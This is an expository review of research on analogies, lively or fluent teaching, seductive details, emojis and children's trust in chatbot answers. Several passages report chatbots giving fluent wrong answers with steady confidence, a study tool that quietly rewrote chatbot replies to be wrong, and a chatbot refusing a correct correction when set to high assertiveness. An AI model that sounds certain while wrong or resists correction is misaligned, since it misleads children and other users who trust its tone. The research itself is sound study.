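Adults make the same mistake. *The Elements of Item Response Theory* (2012) lists the belief that black holes are like huge vacuum cleaners among college students' misconceptions, and *Five misconceptions about black holes* (2019) includes the idea that their gravity absorbs everything. Neither source shows that the vacuum cleaner comparison caused the belief, which people could also have picked up from science fiction.

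Simply telling people that the comparison is wrong leaves a gap. *Black Holes and Vacuum Cleaners* (2017), which is about labels for space images, includes questions from readers. One asked what a black hole is like if it isn't like a vacuum cleaner. Another wanted to know where the dust and stars go after the black hole has sucked them up, having evidently carried over the bag. Following Spiro and colleagues, a better answer would state the limit and add a second comparison. Here is one that also keeps to the museum's 50 words:

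> A black hole is like a vacuum cleaner for things that come too close, because they can't get out again. But it pulls with gravity, like the Sun does, instead of sucking. If the Sun became a black hole that was just as heavy as it is now, Earth would keep going round it in the dark.

The second comparison is to the Sun. A child already knows that the Earth goes round the Sun without falling in. The Moon would work too. According to a children's page from the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, life on Earth would carry on much as normal if a black hole of the same mass replaced the Moon.

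### Analogies written by language models

Models use analogies far more readily than people do. Sirnoorkar and colleagues showed American physics students a graph of how the energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. They asked the students to explain it to second graders, who are about seven or eight, and then to have a chatbot do the same. Of the students' 839 explanations, 60% contained no comparison, while 96% of the chatbots' explanations contained an analogy. The students were able to think of analogies, since nearly all of them did when told to relate the graph to their own interests.

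Sirnoorkar and colleagues didn't score the chatbots' analogies for accuracy, but they print some of the answers. One, a dry paragraph with no comparison, says that the energy reaches a maximum at the atoms' resting distance, although a sentence earlier it correctly says that the energy is at a minimum there. Another compares the atoms to Goldilocks finding the right bed, and correctly says that the energy rises on both sides of the best distance. The rubber band it uses to represent the pull between the atoms is less accurate, because a band pulls harder the further you stretch it, whereas the pull between distant atoms fades. One student's comparison to friendship got this right, as friends who haven't met for years drift apart.

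The fullest test with pupils is *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* by Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese high school textbooks, and only 16 of the 30 were correct. Some of the others had everyday objects behaving in impossible ways, or used one object to stand for two different things. When the researchers added rules against these errors to the prompt, 16 of 30 were again correct. They then had the model choose its best analogy for each concept. All five choices in biology were correct, but in physics three of the five were wrong and a fourth was an example rather than an analogy.

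Next, 49 pupils aged 15 to 17 took a test on four concepts that they hadn't studied. Half got textbook explanations, and the rest got the same explanations preceded by analogies from GPT-4o. The results cover the 44 who completed the test.

| Topic | Quality of the analogies | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (blood sugar, immune response) | Both correct | Higher with analogies (p = 0.042) | Higher |
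| Physics (nuclear fission and fusion, wave-particle duality) | One wrong, one correct but fanciful | No clear difference | Higher |

The gain in biology is only just significant, and it may not have come from the analogies' explanatory value. The biology texts were long, and one pupil found the comparisons useful for getting an overview and spotting key terms, which a plain summary could also have provided. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it also occurred in physics, where the answers did not clearly improve. Within each group, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the answers were right.

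Even a correct analogy did some harm. The one for the immune response included the cells that release antibodies but left out the cells that recognise the invader. On a question about this, accuracy was 0.27 lower in the group with analogies, a difference of about six pupils out of 22, and some pupils in that group had apparently given both jobs to the same cells. The textbook explanation on the same sheet had the right answer. But two of the four pupils interviewed from this group said that they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear, so they over-relied on the analogy even without emojis or flattery.

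Analogies did better once teachers had chosen and edited them. For a week, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught one class with GPT-4o's analogies and another without. They used six of the 13 analogies and changed three. The biology teacher rejected one that compared proteins that speed up reactions to a high-speed lift, because lifts carry things and pupils might confuse these proteins with ones that transport substances. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on one piece of homework. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from only two classes and the teachers knew which class had the analogies. Shao and colleagues warn that younger pupils may respond differently, because they know less about the world and have less practice with analogies.

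Newer models still make mistakes of this type. Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, showed ten computing students analogies that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had built around the students' hobbies. One analogy compared recursion to a badminton rally. In recursion, a program solves a problem by running itself on smaller and smaller versions of it. A student who played badminton objected that nothing makes a rally get smaller, and suggested golf, where each stroke tends to cover less distance than the last. Most students found the analogies more engaging or memorable than plain explanations. One admitted to being less critical because the analogy was tailored to them, while another trusted it less for the same reason.

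These students had already passed a course on the concepts, so they knew both things being compared. Bernstein and Sibia argue that a learner needs to know both to judge an analogy properly. A child who asks about black holes and is told they are like vacuum cleaners usually knows only about vacuum cleaners.

### Telling a simplification from a falsehood

Every analogy breaks down somewhere, so a breakdown alone doesn't make one unacceptable. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but the comparison can still be valuable if the teacher recognises where it falls short.

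A workable way to test an explanation is to ask what a child would predict from it, and whether a later lesson would add to that prediction or have to correct it.

| Explanation | What a child might predict | A later lesson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more than red | Blue light comes from all over the sky | Adds violet | Simplification |
| A cell is like a restaurant kitchen | Different parts of a cell do different jobs | Adds how cells divide | Simplification |
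| Astronauts float because there is no gravity | A ball dropped from a tower as high as the space station would float | Takes it back: the ball would fall | False |
| A black hole is a cosmic vacuum cleaner | The Earth would get sucked in if the Sun became one | Takes it back | Misleading unless the answer states the limit |

The test has to apply to the child's predictions because checking each sentence for accuracy would miss some problems. GPT-4o's statements about antibodies were true, but pupils still drew a false conclusion from what it had left out. An adult can only guess in advance which conclusions a particular child will draw, but can easily find out by asking the child, for example, what would happen to the Earth if the Sun turned into a black hole.

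## Entertaining lessons and what pupils learn from them

A child can enjoy an answer, feel that it made sense and still not know what would happen to the Earth. Education researchers found this gap long before chatbots existed, by comparing students' opinions of a lesson with their scores on a test afterwards. They mostly used lectures, texts and slides, and mostly tested university students, so the results for school pupils appear separately below.

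### Dr Fox and his successors

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an account of a famous hoax. They introduced an actor to medical educators as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He lectured on game theory and the training of doctors, though he knew nothing about either. He had prepared from a five-page magazine article, and the researchers had told him to fill the hour with vague references, contradictions and irrelevant funny stories. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) reports that over 90% of the audience found the talk interesting and well organised, and that nobody suspected a hoax.

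The lecture doesn't quite show that a good performer can make an audience believe it has learned something, though people often cite it as proof. There was no dull version of the lecture for comparison and no test, and as Walker points out in a short commentary, nobody asked the audience whether they had understood. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several new groups of students and asked them directly what they had learned. The students rated the lecture highly, as in 1973, but didn't believe it had taught them anything.

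The next experiments used lectures with real content. Ware and Reed Williams varied both how much a lecture covered and how lively the delivery was, then had 207 students rate it and take a 26-question test. The abstract, which Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints, gives two results:

- Students learned more from the lively lectures than from the flat ones, and more from lectures that covered more.
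- When the delivery was flat, students gave higher ratings to the lectures that covered more. When it was lively, their ratings no longer depended on how much the lecture covered.

The lively style helped students learn, but it also hid missing content from the raters. The extra jokes can't fully explain the learning, because Coats and Smidchens had earlier found a similar benefit from energetic delivery when lecturers used the same script word for word.

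How much a lively delivery helps students learn depends largely on whether they have another reason to pay attention. *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalysed two of these studies. When students had an incentive to learn, as in a real course, a lively delivery raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while their test scores depended on the content. Without an incentive, the delivery affected test scores more than the content did. A child who asks a chatbot about dinosaurs out of curiosity already has an incentive, but one who is trying to get through a worksheet may need some entertainment to keep reading.

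### The fluent lecturer

Dr Fox's style mixed jokes, authority and enthusiasm. Later researchers isolated one part of it, *fluency*, meaning smooth and confident delivery. In 2013, Shana Carpenter, Miko Wilford and two colleagues made two one-minute videos with the same script. In one, the lecturer faced the camera and spoke easily without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from her notes and stumbled over words. Students rated her teaching 4.2 out of 5 in the fluent video and 1.5 in the hesitant one. Those who saw the fluent video expected to remember about twice as much as they did, while those who saw the hesitant one predicted their scores fairly well. The two groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

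This false confidence could do harm if it made students stop studying too soon. But when students in a second experiment could study the script after the video, those who had seen the fluent lecturer spent about as long on it as the others.

Because one minute is short for a lesson, Carpenter and colleagues switched to a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal, such as a ship on a radar screen, from noise. Students could hear the lecturer but not see her. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022), students later watched the same lecture on their own computers. The table gives the results of both studies, with the fluent lecture first in each pair.

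| Experiment | Students | Average test score | "How well have you learned this?" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, test at once | 70 | 66% / 65% | 2.8 / 2.6 |
| The same, test after 10 minutes | 102 | 56% / 62% | 2.3 / 2.2 |
| The same, test after a day | 91 | 60% / 52% * | 3.3 / 2.8 * |
| Witherby and Carpenter, first experiment | 112 | 61% / 54% | 2.7 / 2.2 * |
| The same, second experiment | 214 | 56% / 55% | 2.8 / 2.4 * |

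An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant by the usual standard, before any correction for the number of questions the researchers asked.

Across the five experiments, weighted by their size, the fluent lecture raised scores by just under two percentage points. That could easily be chance, although a benefit of up to about five points would also fit the data. The students' sense of having learned rose more consistently. To compare the two, researchers use the *effect size* $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For the test after a day, this is

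$$d = \frac{60 - 52}{18.5} \approx 0.43$$

In Witherby and Carpenter's experiments, fluency raised students' sense of having learned by 0.52 and 0.41, with no significant effect on what they scored.

Oddly, students who watched the fluent lecture did not predict significantly higher test scores in any of the five experiments. The wording of the question may explain this. "How well have you learned this?" is vague enough that a good lecturer can raise students' answers. Predicting a score makes people think about how hard the material is and how good their memory is, which students most often said they had considered. In the experiment with the one-day delay, only 12 of the students who heard the fluent lecture said they had relied heavily on the lecturer in making their prediction, and those 12 were overconfident.

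Replications differ on whether a lecturer's fluency affects learning. In Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues' *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (2018), fluent delivery of a 31-minute lecture raised students' confidence but not how much they learned. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues' *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (2020) repeated the 2013 study with two videos in a row, and across three experiments the fluent lecturer improved both recall and confidence. Wilford had also worked on the 2013 study, so the different results can't be explained by a sceptical outsider using different methods.

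Students can also underrate a lesson that works. In introductory physics courses, researchers randomly assigned university students to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated teachers. Both groups had the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. Working on a problem makes people aware of what they can't do, and they can easily mistake that awareness for a sign of a bad lesson.

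All the participants in these fluency studies were university students. Reading a chatbot's answer is also slightly different for a child, because a chatbot never says "um" or loses its place, and its wrong answers are normally as fluent as its right ones.

### Interesting details that get in the way

Adding interesting material to a lesson can also reduce what students learn from it. In 1998, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students an explanation of how lightning forms. Students whose version included extra pictures and short anecdotes about the effects of lightning strikes remembered and understood less of the explanation than the others. The anecdotes were seductive details, meaning that they were interesting but did not help explain how lightning forms.

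There are three main accounts of how such details do harm, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Account | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The learner attends to the anecdote instead of the explanation | Highlighting the main points |
| Disruption | The anecdote interrupts a chain of causes, so the learner doesn't connect the steps | Numbering or signposting the steps |
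| Wrong prior knowledge | The anecdote brings injuries to mind, and the learner organises the lesson around those instead of electric charge | Moving the anecdote to the end |

Harp and Mayer tried remedies of all three kinds, and only moving the details to the end helped, which supports the third account. The newest evidence points more to mental effort. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, found that the details did harm mainly by adding *extraneous load*, which is mental effort that doesn't help anyone learn, such as working out what an anecdote has to do with electric charge. The difficulty of the subject itself and the useful effort of making sense of it played no significant part.

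A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments. This one used 177 results from 50 studies and found an average effect of −0.16. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a loss of about three points. The loss was largest for comprehension, then recall, then *transfer*, which means using what you have learned to solve a new problem. Earlier estimates were larger. Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* describes a medium negative effect in a 2012 meta-analysis of 39 results and a small to moderate one in a 2020 meta-analysis of 68.

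An effect this small also explains why single experiments disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For 0.16 that is about 625, and experiments in this field often have a few dozen. Some will find no harm, and a few will find a benefit, even if the average is right. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, raise a further problem, which is that studies of seductive details often have confounds. An obvious one is length: a lesson with anecdotes added is also longer, so a learner may be tired or short of time by the end.

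Still, the harm seems to depend on certain conditions. According to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), which describes the 2020 meta-analysis, it was worse when the details were next to a diagram, didn't move, or appeared in a paper lesson. Moving details can also get in the way, as Pink and Newton (2020) found in *Decorative animations impair recall and are a source of extraneous cognitive load*. In an online mathematics lesson, beginners did worse with seductive pictures than with instructional or decorative ones, while advanced students did about equally well with all three. Children may therefore be more at risk, since they are beginners at most subjects.

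In *Does high perceptual load assist in reducing the seductive details effect?* (2021), the harm disappeared when the lesson itself placed heavy demands on perception, perhaps because learners then had no attention to spare for the entertaining extras. A short answer on a phone screen probably isn't that demanding. Wang reports a more practical remedy in *An Investigation of the Seductive Details Effect*, where prompting learners to explain the material to themselves overcame the harm. A parent could try this by asking the child to explain the answer back.

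Two experiments with school pupils had different results. *Effects of Seductive Details on Multimedia Learning* (2014) had 78 Chinese middle-school pupils study a lesson about the economy of an American state. Those who got no seductive details recalled more main ideas than those who got them at the beginning or end. This fits the general pattern, but it does not fit Harp and Mayer's finding that details at the end do little harm. In *Testing the seductive details effect* (2021), pupils of about 17 did better on transfer when the lesson contained a longer irrelevant text than when it contained a shorter one or none. Extra pictures brought no such gain. One group had only 30 pupils, so the benefit of the longer text could be chance, but a good story might also have kept some pupils reading.

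Most of the studies in the 2020 meta-analysis used lessons of six to 12 minutes, whereas an ordinary class lasts nearly an hour. They also measured only learning. As Washington State University notes, a joke may make a pupil less anxious about mathematics, and that benefit would not show up on a test given ten minutes later.

### Faces, colours and friendly wording

Other researchers add appealing features to lessons and find that people learn more. *Emotional design* means changing a lesson's appearance but not its content to make it more pleasant. In a typical experiment, students learn how a virus infects a cell. One group sees plain drawings and the other sees the same drawings in warm colours, with expressive faces on the virus and the cell.

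When researchers pooled such experiments in 2018, they found average gains of 0.39 standard deviations for remembering the material (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.60) and 0.33 for transfer (0.20 to 0.45). On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, those are gains of about eight and seven points. Emotional design also improved some measures of motivation and feeling. The learning gains are about twice the size of the harm from seductive details, but they come from different experiments, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show whether a cheerful lesson is worth it.

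The averages combine colours with faces, which may work quite differently. The version used for comparison can also be very plain. In an experiment with 12- and 13-year-olds, it was entirely in shades of grey, so any gain may be due more to the drawbacks of grey than to the benefits of bright colours. The pooled figures also don't include a separate estimate for young children.

The evidence on friendly wording looks similar. *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 reviews of research on teaching with words and pictures. The reviews support removing seductive details, but also support human-like features and a personal style of writing. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* describes a meta-analysis of Mayer's own experiments from 1990 to 2022, in which the average gain from all the design strategies was 0.37. Removing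 seductive details and using conversational language such as "you" were among the most reliable strategies. Mayer was involved in all these experiments, so the figure may be higher than other teachers would get.

The same research that recommends friendliness also warns against fun facts, because they can distract readers from the lesson. Writing "your lungs" instead of "the lungs" is friendly without adding any text, and it keeps the reader thinking about lungs. A story about a man who swallowed a whistle would also be friendly, but it would leave many readers thinking about the whistle.

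### Emojis in an answer

No experiment seems to have tested whether emojis in an explanation change what children learn from it. The studies above can only suggest what to expect. Their most useful distinction is between features that are part of the explanation and features that are not. A face on a virus draws attention to what the learner has to follow, whereas an anecdote about a lightning strike distracts from it. Different emojis in the same answer about why the sky is blue could therefore have different effects.

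| Emoji | Where it appears | Plausible effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| 🔵 and 🔴 | Next to the light that bounces around and the light that goes nearly straight | Helps a little, by showing which colour does what |
| ✨ | After the last sentence | Little or none |
| 🌊 | After "That's why the sky is blue!" | Harms a little, by suggesting that the sky reflects the sea |

The wave is the most worrying of these because it brings the wrong knowledge to mind, and a child who already half believes the sea theory may take it as support. All three effects are probably small, because a child reads past an emoji in a fraction of a second, while the seductive details used in experiments are usually whole pictures or passages of text. The Moon made of cheese is closer to those details, since it took up most of Claude's answer for the museum.

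Emojis could also help indirectly, by keeping a reluctant reader going. A child who finishes a paragraph because of a row of dinosaur emojis may learn more than they would from a plain answer they abandoned halfway, just as students without an incentive learned more from the lively lecturers. But the child would probably learn less if half the paragraph were dinosaur jokes.

If decorative emojis did as much harm as the average seductive detail, an experiment comparing answers with and without them would need about 1,250 children to detect it. It would also have to test what the children could explain, preferably a day later. Asking them how much they had learned would be easier but might mislead, because students also gave the fluent lecturer high ratings on that question.

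## Pupils judging wrong ChatGPT answers

In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed five real ChatGPT answers to 26 girls in American middle schools, where pupils are usually 11 to 14, and asked which were correct. One answer was just four numbered steps for using a program, with no emojis or jokes. The study is therefore about surface cues such as layout and detail, which both serious and cheerful answers can have.

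### Three wrong answers out of five

The girls came from two free programmes at a university. ScienceStars was a one-day event, where 14 girls had a 45-minute workshop. CompuJam was an after-school programme that had already covered some computing, and its 12 girls had 90 minutes. Only ten of the 26 had heard of ChatGPT. Before the game, the researchers showed the girls gift lists that ChatGPT had written for girls and for boys and discussed with them whether the lists were biased, so the girls already knew it had faults.

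Each girl then marked the five answers on her own sheet as correct, incorrect or unsure, and gave her reasons. ChatGPT was right that other cities have more bridges than the city the girls were in, and that Ohio and Pennsylvania never fought a war. The other three answers were wrong.

| Wrong answer | ScienceStars girls who marked it correct | CompuJam girls who marked it correct | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
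| The result of 32,874 × 34,918, with working | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| A list of seven papers on machine learning | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| Four steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| All three | 57% | 61% | 59% |

The girls did best on the multiplication, which was the easiest answer to check because it takes only pen and paper. Checking a reading list takes a search engine, and the only sure way to check the software steps is to try them, which the girls couldn't do because they had only screenshots. For the reading list and the steps, "unsure" was probably the most sensible judgement.

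The paper's results table leaves out the two right answers, which makes the 59% hard to interpret. If the girls also accepted 60% of the right answers, they couldn't tell right from wrong, but if they accepted 95%, they had noticed quite a lot of the errors.

### Neat steps and visible working

Solyst and colleagues give two main reasons why wrong answers convinced the girls. They call one *aesthetic legitimacy*, meaning that the layout and extra details made an answer look right. One girl trusted the software steps because "it labels out the steps". Another trusted the reading list because "the answer shows dates and specific years", and somebody else thought an answer with "good facts behind" it was probably right.

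The other is *perceived transparency*, meaning that ChatGPT seemed to show how it reached its answer. One girl accepted the multiplication because "it did the process of normal multiplication". But a language model can write out working that has little to do with its final answer, and even a faithful account of a calculation can contain a mistake.

These cues aren't silly. Somebody who writes numbered instructions for a website has often tried them, and an author who gives a year has often looked it up. How much a cue should persuade a reader depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong answers:

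$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 60% of the right instructions on websites have numbered steps and only 20% of the wrong ones do. Seeing numbered steps then triples the odds that the instructions are right. If a chatbot numbers its steps 90% of the time, whether the instructions are right or wrong, numbered steps are no evidence that its instructions are right. A pupil who learned the cue from books and websites will still find it convincing.

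Some of the usual advice has the same problem. As Solyst and colleagues point out, schools teach pupils to check who wrote something and where it appeared, but a chatbot's answer has no author to look up. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which pupils can open and check.

### Doing the multiplication

Several of the girls compared ChatGPT to Google or to "an advanced Alexa", and they expected it to be at least as good at arithmetic as a calculator. One wasn't sure about such a big number but reasoned that "calculators can easily get the answers and have for many years". Another found the mistake "very shocking".

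The correct product is 1,147,894,332. The paper gives ChatGPT's answer as 1,147,010, which starts with the right four digits but is about a thousand times too small. A pupil could have caught this without doing the whole multiplication. Both numbers are bigger than 30,000, so the answer must be more than 900 million. It must also end in 2, because 4 × 8 = 32, and ChatGPT's ended in 0.

At ScienceStars, the visible working helped some girls catch the mistake. They noticed something odd about ChatGPT's method and did the multiplication themselves. Others saw this and joined in, and most of the group marked the answer as wrong. Very few of the CompuJam girls tried the multiplication, and eight of the 12 accepted the answer, although they had more computing experience. So showing the working can help pupils who go through it, but it can also mislead those who only see that it is there.

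The difference between the groups, 36% against 67%, may be due to chance. With so few girls, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four even if both groups were equally good at judging the answers. The ScienceStars girls also influenced each other, so one alert pupil may account for several of the right judgements.

The study has other limitations. The girls had volunteered, and their parents could get them to a university, so they may have been keener on science than most. The answers came from an early version of ChatGPT, and current models are much better at arithmetic. The biggest limitation is that no group saw the same wrong answers in a plain style, with the software steps written as an ordinary paragraph, so the study can't show how many girls the numbering convinced. The reasons they wrote on their sheets are useful evidence, but people often explain a judgement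 by pointing to whatever is easiest to see.

Once the researchers had revealed the mistakes, the girls became more critical. One asked why anybody should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. But soon afterwards they were planning future uses for AI, including "solving cancer". Nobody tested them again, so the study doesn't show whether they later checked their homework answers more carefully.

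### How young children treat a source that has been wrong

Much younger children already notice who makes mistakes. In 2007, Elisabeth Pasquini and three colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two people naming familiar objects, one of whom made more mistakes. The children then chose whose name for an unfamiliar object to believe. Four-year-olds tended to believe the more accurate person even when both had made mistakes. Three-year-olds did so only when that person had made none.

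Children treat machines in much the same way. Li Xiaoqian and colleagues in Singapore tested children aged three to five with either a person or a small humanoid robot, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. The children accepted new information from a person or robot that had been accurate before, but not from one that seemed unreliable, Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports. The youngest were more forgiving of an inaccurate person than of an inaccurate robot.

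In another experiment, children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with a person or a robot that first gave right answers and then a run of wrong ones. The older children lost trust faster than both the younger ones and a comparison group of adults. They kept their trust longer if the robot apologised for its mistake, but an apology from a person made no such difference. That could matter for chatbots, which usually apologise at once when a user points out an error.

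In all these experiments, the children could recognize the mistakes. A four-year-old knows that a ball isn't a shoe, but an eight-year-old who asks a chatbot how big the Moon is doesn't know the answer, so a wrong one gives the child no reason to trust the chatbot less.

Children can also judge an explanation by whether it explains anything. In 2017, Candice Mills, Judith Danovitch and two colleagues gave children aged six, eight and ten explanations about unfamiliar animals. Some were circular, meaning they only repeated the question in other words. When choosing between a circular explanation and a proper one, all three age groups preferred the proper one. Rating one explanation at a time was harder. The eight- and ten-year-olds gave circular ones lower marks, but the six-year-olds did so less clearly. A child using a chatbot faces this harder task, because there is no second answer to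 compare with the first.

A six-year-old might therefore be satisfied with "The sky is blue because blue is its special colour! 💙", which explains nothing. Older children who can spot circular explanations can still believe false ones. For example, the claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea is wrong but not circular, since it gives a cause.

Children also learn early to use confidence as a cue. Three-year-olds doubt a statement more if the speaker adds "I think". By about eight, children can weigh two witnesses who disagree and lean towards the more confident one, according to PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*. Relying on confidence works reasonably well with people who know when they are unsure, but less well with chatbots, which tend to sound sure whether they are right or wrong.

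### A parent in the next room

By age seven, children often prefer technology to people when they want facts, including science facts, current events and predictions about the future. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report this from their own research.

The most direct comparison with a modern chatbot is an experiment from Uppsala University in Sweden, which Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) reports that the experiment tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and a tablet running ChatGPT with a lively voice. For each of 21 questions, the child chose either the parent or ChatGPT, and only the chosen one answered.

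The researchers scored each type of question from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to 7, for one who always chose ChatGPT. With seven questions of each type, an average score of $s$ means that children took

$$\frac{7 + s}{2}$$

of them to ChatGPT.

| Type of question | Example | Six-year-olds: questions taken to ChatGPT | Eight-year-olds: questions taken to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
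| Facts | How far away the Moon is | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Other people | What it means if somebody keeps looking at you but says nothing | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | The child's first word | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

The children had a sensible idea of what each source was likely to know. One said that "the AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Surprisingly, they took questions about other people to ChatGPT as readily as questions about the Moon, although a parent may well know, for example, who has been staring and why.

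Overall, 82% also said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 thought that the parent knew more. These two beliefs are compatible, since an encyclopaedia can contain mistakes and still cover more than a parent knows, though Astor and colleagues call the combination a paradox. But knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes isn't enough for a child to recognise which answer contains one.

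The experiment measured whom the children asked, and they may have been less willing to believe the answers than to ask for them. In an earlier study with an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, children preferred to ask the device but were no more likely to accept its information than a person's. The Uppsala children had just spent five minutes chatting with ChatGPT and had seen a demonstration of what it could do, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. All of them heard the same voice, so the experiment didn't test whether a flatter voice would have attracted fewer questions.

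Adults may be no better protected. In *Honest machines?*, Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze (2024) review research and conclude that children respond more strongly to a machine's human-like features, while adults seem more likely to trust it too much as a source of information. They add that nobody yet knows whether this difference comes from growing older or from having grown up with different technology.

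### Chatbots built by pupils

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied what children trust by having 115 pupils build 119 chatbots. The pupils wrote rules and a personality for each chatbot and set sliders to low, medium or high, which the researchers counted as 1, 2 and 3. A chatbot set to low confidence began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", while one set to high confidence simply stated the answer. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its reasoning and its limits.

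| Age group | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 to 9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10 to 13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14 to 18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups made their chatbots more confident than the oldest pupils did, and the oldest pupils made theirs more transparent. Age may not be the reason, because the pupils aged 10 to 13 attended a two-day summer camp, while the oldest had online lessons over six weeks. The oldest group also had only 15 pupils. Ozturk and colleagues leave the age differences for later studies to test.

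Some pupils who chose high confidence knew that it didn't make a chatbot accurate. Pupils aged 10 to 13 built 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and ten of these gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil turned confidence "way up" for a deliberately wrong chatbot because it had to seem certain even when it was wrong, but chose medium for a study chatbot so that people could correct it. Another called an accurate chatbot and a deliberately wrong one "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". That is a reasonable use of the word, but a child who tells a researcher that a chatbot is trustworthy may not mean that its answers are true.

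The tool also made some answers wrong without telling the pupils. When a pupil tested a chatbot, another model graded the pupil's instructions for clarity, precision and coherence. If any grade was low, the tool rewrote the chatbot's answer to make it wrong while keeping it fluent and in the same style. The rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough.

A pupil in the middle group noticed that the chatbot was making a lot of things up and added a rule telling it to double-check information. The pupil said this helped a lot, because the reasoning on the screen now included the words "double check the information". The pupil took these words as evidence that the chatbot had checked, much as one of the girls had trusted the multiplication because she could see the working. The answers may well have improved, but quite possibly because the extra rule raised the grade and switched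 off the rewriting.

An older pupil tried correcting a chatbot that had made a false statement. The chatbot refused to change its answer when its confidence and assertiveness were set high, but accepted the correction when both were set to medium. The medium setting only helps a pupil who already knows the right answer, and a chatbot that accepts corrections easily may also accept wrong ones. Ozturk and colleagues studied the pupils' designs and explanations but don't report what share of the inserted errors the pupils caught.

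For the youngest pupils, being trustworthy seemed to be largely about being nice. One teacher described a discussion in which a pupil couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everybody's picnic. Ozturk and colleagues suggest letting children compare a friendly chatbot that gives wrong answers with a cold one that gives right answers. That would test whether friendliness hides errors much better than anything in their own study.

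In an online experiment, 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two versions of a chatbot's reply to somebody with an everyday social problem. One version was warm and sounded like a friend, while the other was informational and made clear that it came from a machine. The adolescents rated the warm chatbot as more trustworthy but found both about equally helpful. The experiment doesn't show whether the warm style would have made them accept a false fact, because a question about a friendship has no single factual answer.

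### What children ask of an answer

Children do care about accuracy when they choose the criteria for judging chatbots. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, worked with 37 American pupils aged nine and ten. The pupils tried six chatbots for purposes such as homework, cooking and songwriting, then made up their own criteria and rated each chatbot as best, average or worst. The recurring criteria were accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity, friendliness and responsiveness to feelings.

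Long answers didn't impress the pupils. One complained that a six-paragraph response was hard to understand, and another found the long paragraphs "very intimidating". They disagreed about how friendly the chatbot was, with one calling it "almost like a real person" and another "emotionless". So a friendly tone that adults add to please children may please only some of them.

The pupils also wanted explanations in steps. One pupil stuck on 457 ÷ 9 asked for a reminder of how long division works, because just getting the answer "would be cheating". Steps help with this, which makes it harder to warn pupils about them. A chatbot that stopped numbering its steps might fool fewer people, but it would be worse at teaching long division.

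### Practice at catching errors

In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) gave 63 American pupils a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and sneakers. The pupils were either about seven or between 12 and 14, and they generally trusted it. Several tested it first with questions they could already answer. One asked which dinosaurs could fly and how big a pterodactyl was, and decided the chatbot was reliable when its answers matched what she knew.

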